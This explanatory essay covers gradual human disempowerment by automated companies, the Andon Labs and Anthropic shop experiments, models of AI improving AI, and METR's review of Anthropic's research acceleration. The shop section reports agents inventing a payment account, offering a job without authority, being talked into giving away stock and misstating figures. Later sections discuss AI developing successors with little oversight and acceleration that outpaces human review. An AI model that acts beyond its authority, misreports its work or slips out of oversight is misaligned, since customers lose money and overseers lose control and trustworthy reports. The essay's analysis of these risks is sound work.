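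Solving a problem in one institution can create a problem in another. For example, a government could tax automated companies and pay every citizen an income. Citizens would depend on that income to live, but the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or similar sources and have less reason to listen to their people. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

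### Customers, owners, laws and votes

Companies need customers, but that does not ensure that most people will have money to spend. The simplest objection is that companies cannot prosper by making everyone poor. However, each company gains by cutting its own wage bill, because most of its customers work for somebody else. Companies can also sell to one another and to whoever still has money.

Ownership is a better defence. People with shares would receive income from automated companies without working, and pension funds or a national investment fund could spread the shares widely. This would have to happen early, because people who have lost their wages cannot buy shares. Owners would also need to be able to direct the companies. Even the Western Railroad's directors struggled to follow what their managers were doing, and automated companies would be harder still to supervise if their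 decisions were too complex for anyone to understand. If only a few people owned the companies and could control them, humans would still direct the economy, but most people would have no part in directing it.

Legislatures can also decide what companies may do without a person's approval. For example, they could make a named employee liable for every large contract. This would keep people formally in charge, but Bainbridge's objection to human monitors applies here. Governments may hesitate to impose this rule if companies can move to a country without it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may come to draft and interpret the law itself, until citizens need AI to understand their own rights.

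Voting seems to be the most direct answer to the argument, because people keep the vote when they lose their jobs. Retired people no longer supply labour, yet politicians compete for their support. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so a government can receive large revenues from a resource and still answer to its voters. However, Norway still needed its citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue while officials relied on AI for advice, policies and the wording of laws. Strong democratic institutions would probably keep governments answerable to voters for longer, but no country has yet tested whether those institutions can last when the state needs almost nothing from its people.

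Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked conflict, and people often changed how their societies used them. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that automated companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that opposition could be strong enough to bring the loop gain below 1, and neither side has estimated the gain. Past opposition had mixed results. The Luddites fought machines and lost, but Parliament eventually forced railway companies to fit automatic brakes.

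### An office shop, a boutique and a café

This argument assumes that AI can run a company. The evidence so far comes from small experiments, most of them involving Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents.

| Experiment | What the AI controlled | Financial result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase, 2025 | Stock, prices, reordering, replies to customers | Lost money | Filled the shelves and acted as wholesaler |
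| Office shops in three cities, second phase, 2025 | The same, with better research and sales tools | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Approved purchases, delivered goods, stopped bad deals |
| San Francisco boutique, from April 2026 | A $100,000 budget, design, stock, hiring and dismissal | Reportedly losing money in September | Signed the lease, helped with permits, legally employed the staff |
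| Stockholm café, 2026 | Budget and operations | Reportedly did well at first | Signed the lease |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started the office shop with Andon Labs and called it Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. A Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran it badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It made its largest loss by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had invented.

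Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer models ran the business and could see what each item had cost. By the end, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It reduced discounts by about 80 per cent, but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It once told Claudius that revenue of $2,649.20 was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, when the shortfall was $12,350.80. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. A company may therefore gain little by having one AI supervise another if both make the same mistakes.

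People also had to rescue the business. Claudius and its chief executive were about to agree a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius offered a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Employees persuaded it that one of them had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to reverse the appointment. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a version of the shop talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

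For its next trial, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a real shop to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month ($270,000 in total) and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and responsibility for two employees. Luna chose the name, the decoration and the stock, which included candles, games and books. It also recruited the staff, but did not schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs guaranteed the employees' pay and said it would step in when necessary.

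In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and somebody had to remind it. Many human managers would have dismissed the same person. The reminder is more revealing, because a company needs managers who remember its rules without help.

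The boutique does not seem to have been a commercial success. SFGATE visited and reported in a headline, relayed by Slashdot, that it had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in it beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The founders had said they did not expect much profit, so a loss there does not show how an AI would do in a business that people had chosen for its likely profit. The café, run by an agent called Mona, had a better start, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported soon after it opened. But a café run by AI attracts curious visitors in its first weeks, and they may not come back.

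In a blog post quoted by Observer, the founders wrote that they want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. They believe AI-run shops are coming whatever they do, and would rather run the first ones themselves and watch them closely. The reasoning is similar in Critch's restaurant group, where each member keeps walking partly because the others will.

### How far firms let AI decide

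Surveys that count companies using AI agents do not show how much authority the agents have, because a company whose agent only drafts contracts counts the same as one whose agent signs them. Kulveit and colleagues propose two better measures, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. By the second measure, Claudius had no authority in 2025, because a person had to approve every purchase. A few months later, Luna had a credit card and could spend up to $100,000.

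An established company may delegate narrower decisions on a much larger scale. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated review came to cover more code changes than human review did, while managers still chose the products and set the targets. If the production web is beginning, its first signs will probably be many small permissions of this kind rather than the appointment of AI chief executives.

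### Dependence as the threshold

In the experiments, Andon Labs and Anthropic set the goals and could change them by rewriting the agents' instructions. In the production web, each board sets a goal for its own company, but nobody sets one for the economy the companies form together. Mistakes in the experimental shops cost at most a few thousand dollars each, and people usually had hours or days to correct them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, errors build up over years and rising incomes may hide them, so people could still act too late to correct them.

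The shops did not improve themselves much. Claudius did better mainly because people gave it a newer model, better tools and stricter instructions. In Critch's story, one of the automated companies writes software that upgrades the management assistants, which completes the feedback loop. But people could lose the ability to direct the economy even with a loop gain below 1, because that only requires the companies to become hard to replace.

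Anthropic could stop its shop by unplugging a fridge. Stopping companies that feed a country would be very different. Suppose that automated companies supply a per cent of its food, and that farms run by people can raise their output each month by r per cent of what the country eats. If the government shuts the companies down, the shortage starts at a per cent and disappears after a/r months. To get through it, the country needs stores equal to

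a²/(2r) per cent of one month's food.

If r is 2 and the companies supply 10 per cent, the country needs a quarter of a month's food in storage. If they supply 80 per cent, it needs sixteen months' worth, so a share eight times as large requires sixty-four times as much stored food. The calculation does not depend on how fast the companies make decisions or how fast they took over the market.

The threshold in this case is therefore economic dependence. People lose the ability to direct the companies when they can no longer survive or afford a shutdown, even if the companies are growing slowly and their owners still have the legal right to close them. A country can cross this threshold without relying on automated companies for a larger share of its food, because r falls as experienced farmers retire and nobody trains their successors. If r dropped from 2 to 0.5, a country that relied on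 these companies for 40 per cent of its food would need sixteen months of stores instead of four.

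## AI that improves AI: the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A country could become dependent on automated companies even if they grew slowly. An older fear about AI concerns speed. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, this machine could design better ones than people can, and there would "then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

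### Good's missing premise

Even if each machine can design a better one, the intelligence explosion that Good predicted does not necessarily follow. If a machine that scores 100 on some scale of intelligence designs one that scores 110, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before (a loop gain of 0.5), the scores keep rising but never pass 120.

Good also had to assume that machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, casts doubt on this by pointing out that chess programs gain less and less from extra computing power. In its example, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so a machine with a score of 1,000,000 improves only twice as fast as one with a score of 1,000, and progress is barely faster than linear.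 In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, who defends Good's thesis, also treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", which has since caused much confusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up, or for AI research done without people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid it as a technical term and ask under what conditions AI progress would accelerate even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed.

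### Deriving the condition

They start from the Jones model, which also describes progress in chips, and apply it to algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, algorithmic efficiency doubles. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

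A 1 per cent rise in efficiency changes the pace of new discoveries in two ways:

1. Earlier discoveries can help researchers, or leave only harder problems. Let a be the resulting percentage change in the pace of discovery.
2. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with research. If efficiency raises capability by c per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the pace of discovery by b per cent, this adds b × c per cent.

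The pace of discovery therefore changes by a + b × c per cent in all. But efficiency is now 1 per cent higher too, so discoveries have to come more than 1 per cent faster for the percentage growth rate to rise. Progress accelerates by itself only if

a + b × c > 1.

In two invented cases, a is 0.4 and c is 0.5. If b is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and progress fades. If b is 1.4, the total is 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. In both cases AI helps to improve AI, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

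| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if the total is 0.8 | Time taken if the total is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sixth | 24 months | 8.5 months |
| Eleventh | 48 months | 6 months |
| Twenty-first | 16 years | 3 months |
| First twenty together | 101 years | 11 years |

The same condition can be written as a loop gain, b × c/(1 − a), which must also exceed 1. The gain is 0.67 in the first case and 1.17 in the second.

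If the total stayed at 1.1 for ever, efficiency would become infinite after about fifteen years. But the hundredth doubling would take nine hours, and no laboratory could train and test a new model that quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one pass round the loop rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite.

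### What can break the loop

The elasticities a, b and c will probably change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add together. If each costs $50 and AI can improve only the second, halving the second's cost cuts the total from $100 to $75. The next two halvings cut the total to $62.50 and then $56.25. The total never falls below $50, however much AI improves the second process.

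The second process starts as half the total cost, so a 1 per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After its cost has halved three times, it is a ninth of the total, and the same improvement raises efficiency by 0.11 per cent. A loop that began with a gain above 1 could therefore fall below 1 within a few rounds. Growth would then speed up briefly and stall until AI could improve the first process too. A natural limit has a similar effect. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip.

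Human labour could be the part that AI cannot improve. Researchers often say that AI lacks "taste", meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. If people still had to do a tenth of the work on every project, one task after another, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly.

Computing power limits AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other development work. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving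 research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be informative but expensive.

Running more AI researchers also takes computing power, and the extra ones may find little. METR's (2026) study of the "expenditure horizon" compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about other problems or later models.

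Some algorithms also need large training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

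Specialists disagree about the role of data in algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues that most of this progress has come from improvements in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering probably gives a one-off gain, because a laboratory can remove the bad text only once. Another group of researchers concluded that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have, which would make a data shortage less likely. AI could also help produce data and practice tasks for later models, at least where a computer can check the answers.

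### Gains confined to tasks that are easy to check

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can help produce training data in mathematics. AI can write many problems and attempted solutions, and developers can keep the ones that pass a check and train the next model on them. They can do much the same with code by running it. But checking whether a company's ten-year strategy was wise takes at least ten years, and even then nobody knows how a different strategy would have turned out.

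Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability enters the feedback loop. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, enough for self-sustaining acceleration inside an AI laboratory, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency also makes further gains 0.2 per cent less beneficial to broad capability. The relevant total for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would be improving twice as fast as at the start, but the broad capability that the laboratory's customers see would be improving only half as fast.

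This separation might not last. A narrow system might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would improve its broad capability too. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith summarises an argument by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because in both, persistence and links between distant fields turn up many easy discoveries. Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers once developers give it enough practice with checkable results.

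Patel's comparison is strongest for tasks whose results a developer can measure at once, such as making a training program run faster. It is weaker for choosing a new kind of model, because a method that works in a small trial may fail in a training run that costs millions. METR notes that most tests of AI research ability use problems with quickly measurable results, so AI could do very well on them and still add little to algorithms that specialists have already refined. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, METR's Charles Foster makes a similar point about another benchmark and treats success on it as an early warning sign.

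### Buying more computing power

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of computing power. In practice, a company with better AI can earn more, buy more chips and use them to train still better AI. This economic loop could accelerate progress even if AI never improved an algorithm.

In the fading case, the gain of the loop through algorithms was 0.67. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, and that the company spends it on more training compute and data. If a 1 per cent rise in both raises capability by 0.5 per cent, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The company also buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. If 1 per cent more of these chips speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent, the formula from Cunningham and colleagues adds

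0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.17.

The three parts add up to 1.08, so a process that would have faded now accelerates. The process now pays for its own computing power, which is therefore no longer an outside input.

The economic loop is slower because companies have to order chips, build data centres and find electricity. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The world's income also limits spending. A company that spends $10 billion on computing and triples its budget every year would be spending $2.4 trillion a year after five years. Investors currently provide much of the money, so spending can exceed revenue for a while, but it could fall quickly if they lost confidence.

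Some researchers expect the wider loop to be stronger in the end. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI improves software and chip technology and produces the chips. According to the paper, this version would very likely accelerate eventually, even if software improvements alone could not.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loop and compare the condition with data on software research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

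They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both roughly tripling each year. At that return, each further doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 ECI points is enough to double research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, evidence that AI made engineers more productive was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, so research productivity rose by at most roughly that much per point. This gives a loop gain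 of a little under 0.6, which would more than double the effect of an outside improvement but would not make progress accelerate by itself.

METR calls the calibration "very loose", partly because the return to research is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and their formula gives very different thresholds depending on which estimate is used, even with research effort still tripling every year.

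| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency a year | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, figure used in the calibration | 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
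| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

On the last estimate, a rise of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But if algorithms have recently improved that fast, research effort has probably also more than tripled each year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

An average over sixteen points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, it would have been about 15 per cent per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, and METR's later study of Anthropic found faster progress on well-specified tasks. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but poor evidence about the following year.

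### Why Naam's estimate is lower

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than twice as strong. Both estimates concern software alone, so the economic loop does not explain the difference.

Much of it could come from how they measure research. The 9 per cent figure accepts the staff's own reports of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues say is very likely an overestimate. Naam gives more weight to finished work. In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam points out that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If research productivity had risen 1.6-fold over the same 16 ECI points, the gain would have been about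 3 per cent per point, and the loop would need to be five times stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues mention a correction that gives almost the same answer. Helping engineers speeds up only the part of research that depends on labour, and salaries have been about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If a 1% increase in labour therefore raises research effort by about a third of 1%, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

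Naam's range therefore seems more plausible for the recent past than a gap of less than two. But the number of experiments is an imperfect measure, because AI might help researchers choose better ones. Naam also calls his calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### If AI did all the research

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for Forethought, are more inclined to expect acceleration, largely because they consider a later stage, when AI could do all the work of human AI researchers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains their test, which is whether doubling research effort while the number of chips stays fixed at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can produce the next doubling.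 80,000 Hours says past research suggests a good chance that it does.

In Davidson's version of the test, which *The AI explosion might never happen* gives in symbols, the return to research, r, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. As with chips, this threshold applies only if better technology adds research effort in equal proportion. Davidson assumes that full automation would do this, so an r of 1.2 would give a loop gain of 1.2. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort rises only 0.56 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in efficiency, so the same r would give a loop gain of 0.67. Davidson and Eth can therefore be right about a future laboratory even if Cunningham and colleagues are right about a present one.

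In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden went on to estimate how large such an acceleration would be. They gave it about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same period. These percentages depend heavily on their judgements about quantities that nobody has measured well.

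The main difficulty is the shortage of computing power for experiments, which Davidson treats as the best objection to his argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If labour accounts for a third of the growth in research effort and computing power for the rest, doubling the AI workforce with the same chips raises research effort by only 26 per cent. For acceleration to sustain itself, r then has to exceed 3, three times the return of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. The threshold is lower if a larger workforce can find ways to learn more from each experiment.

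Naam argues that a larger workforce would achieve less than some researchers assume, even with enough computing power. In their simple model, Davidson and Eth assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, while Chan and colleagues assume that it makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam cites experiments in which adding AI agents helped less and less with hard problems. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2, it takes 32 times as many. He concludes that self-sustaining progress would probably need conceptual breakthroughs as well. However, his evidence comes from teams of identical agents, and each round of AI research would also make individual agents more capable.

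### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. Mikhail Burtsev compares an improvement in AI with an infection that can spread from one generation to the next. His reproduction number is

R = χ × g/σ,

where g is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If g is 3, χ is 0.4 and σ is 1, then R is 1.2 and improvements build on one another. If the laboratory can use only 0.3 of the benefit, R is 0.9 and they die away.

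Burtsev's main contribution is to separate this question from the speed of progress. In his basic model, a laboratory that hires more people or buys more chips moves faster, but R stays the same. Rapid progress, such as a steep rise in benchmark scores, is therefore no proof of a runaway loop, and a loop can cross the threshold while progress still looks ordinary. To find out whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold, researchers would have to measure how much one generation of AI helps with the next.

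The time it takes to develop a new model also limits the speed. If R is 1.2, an extra improvement can grow by at most 20 per cent in each development cycle, however much research the laboratory does at once. Doubling it takes almost four cycles, which is nearly two years if each cycle lasts six months, or less than four months if each lasts one month.

Several laboratories could cross the threshold together even if none could do it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for its rival, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If both start with a gain of 1, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round. A regulator that examined either laboratory separately would count only the 0.7 and conclude that the laboratory's gains were shrinking.

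Burtsev also expects the acceleration to end unless researchers find new methods. In his illustrative model, σ is 2 at the start, 4 when AI is halfway to the limit of current methods, and 20 when it is nine-tenths of the way there. If χ × g stayed at 5, R would start at 2.5 and fall below 1 once AI had covered 60 per cent of the distance. A major discovery could move the limit further away. The numbers are invented, and Burtsev presents his results as demonstrations rather than forecasts.

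Burtsev's model weakens Smith's argument that, if an intelligence explosion is possible, slowing AI down would only delay it for a few years because AI would still reach the threshold. Smith's argument treats the threshold as a fixed level of capability. In Burtsev's model, the threshold also depends on how a laboratory tests and uses new methods, so a rule requiring slower and more thorough checks might keep R below 1 even for very capable AI. The rule would have to cover every laboratory that shares its improvements with the others.

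### Speed is a separate question from direction

The condition a + b × c > 1 concerns only how fast AI improves, not who chooses the goal of the research or whether anyone can change that goal. In Burtsev's model, R can exceed 1 even if people check every new method, provided they work efficiently. A laboratory could also hand all its decisions to AI and still progress slowly because good ideas had become scarce.

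In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball supports using AI to speed up AI research, but thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical oversight. He wants laws to prevent that, and objects to policies that treat every use of AI in AI research as dangerous.

In practice, though, speed affects how much oversight people can manage. Suppose a laboratory's staff need three months to examine a new model for faults, including faults it could pass on to the models it helps to build. In the invented case with a total of 1.1, efficiency takes a year to double at first, which leaves them plenty of time. The twenty-first doubling takes three months, so by the time they finish examining one model, the laboratory can train another with half the computing power. The managers could still order everyone to wait, but each three-month wait would now put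 them a full doubling behind a rival that did not.

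## How much AI speeds up AI research inside the laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of the loop gain partly on a fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Outsiders could not check this figure because the evidence was in unreleased models and private records. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, says that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

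### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they put in as much time as about two and a half full-time people would have and held about 15 interviews. They also had data on training runs, headcount, spending on AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

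METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and later declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment does not cover that question.

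### The estimate of 1.9

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier one |
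|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Looking only at the public models makes it easier to conclude that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old pace.

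The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger uncertainty comes from how the index turns test results into points. Suppose a new model solves 70 out of 100 problems and the previous one solved 50. The new model has improved a great deal if the 20 extra problems range from fairly hard to extremely hard, but a small improvement could have been enough if they are all about equally hard. Different assumptions about this spread of difficulty give the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

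Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also lists reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller than 1.9. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to its normal pace look like acceleration. AECI also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

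However, the index may miss some of the progress that matters most for research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that an unreleased system called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Anthropic's earlier models on AECI. But on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

Most of the METR team settled on about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

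### How much of it was AI?

More chips, more staff or better management could also speed up a laboratory. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. On the main estimate, which puts Anthropic at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate.

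The 80 per cent figure is the least firmly supported number in the assessment. The benchmark scores show a single change of pace around October 2025, but according to METR, the cause shifted from other factors to AI during the following year. The scores alone cannot separate these causes, so the figure depends on interviews and unpublished internal data. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

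The interviews suggest how AI could speed up research. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that staff used to skip some ideas when each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now test many more. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and saw no evidence of one that would halt progress within twelve months. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments already limits the loop. But METR changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it is not confident in its current view.

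### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold a method, but a weaker one to withhold an overall estimate of algorithmic progress, which would show a rival how far ahead Anthropic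 was without revealing how it got there. The estimate would also have helped outsiders calculate the loop gain.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which way the company's interests would bias the published evidence. METR has an interest too, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

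In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this claim with the private evidence. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

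The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after the November assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position under the policy.

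### Why a twelvefold gain is weak evidence

In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

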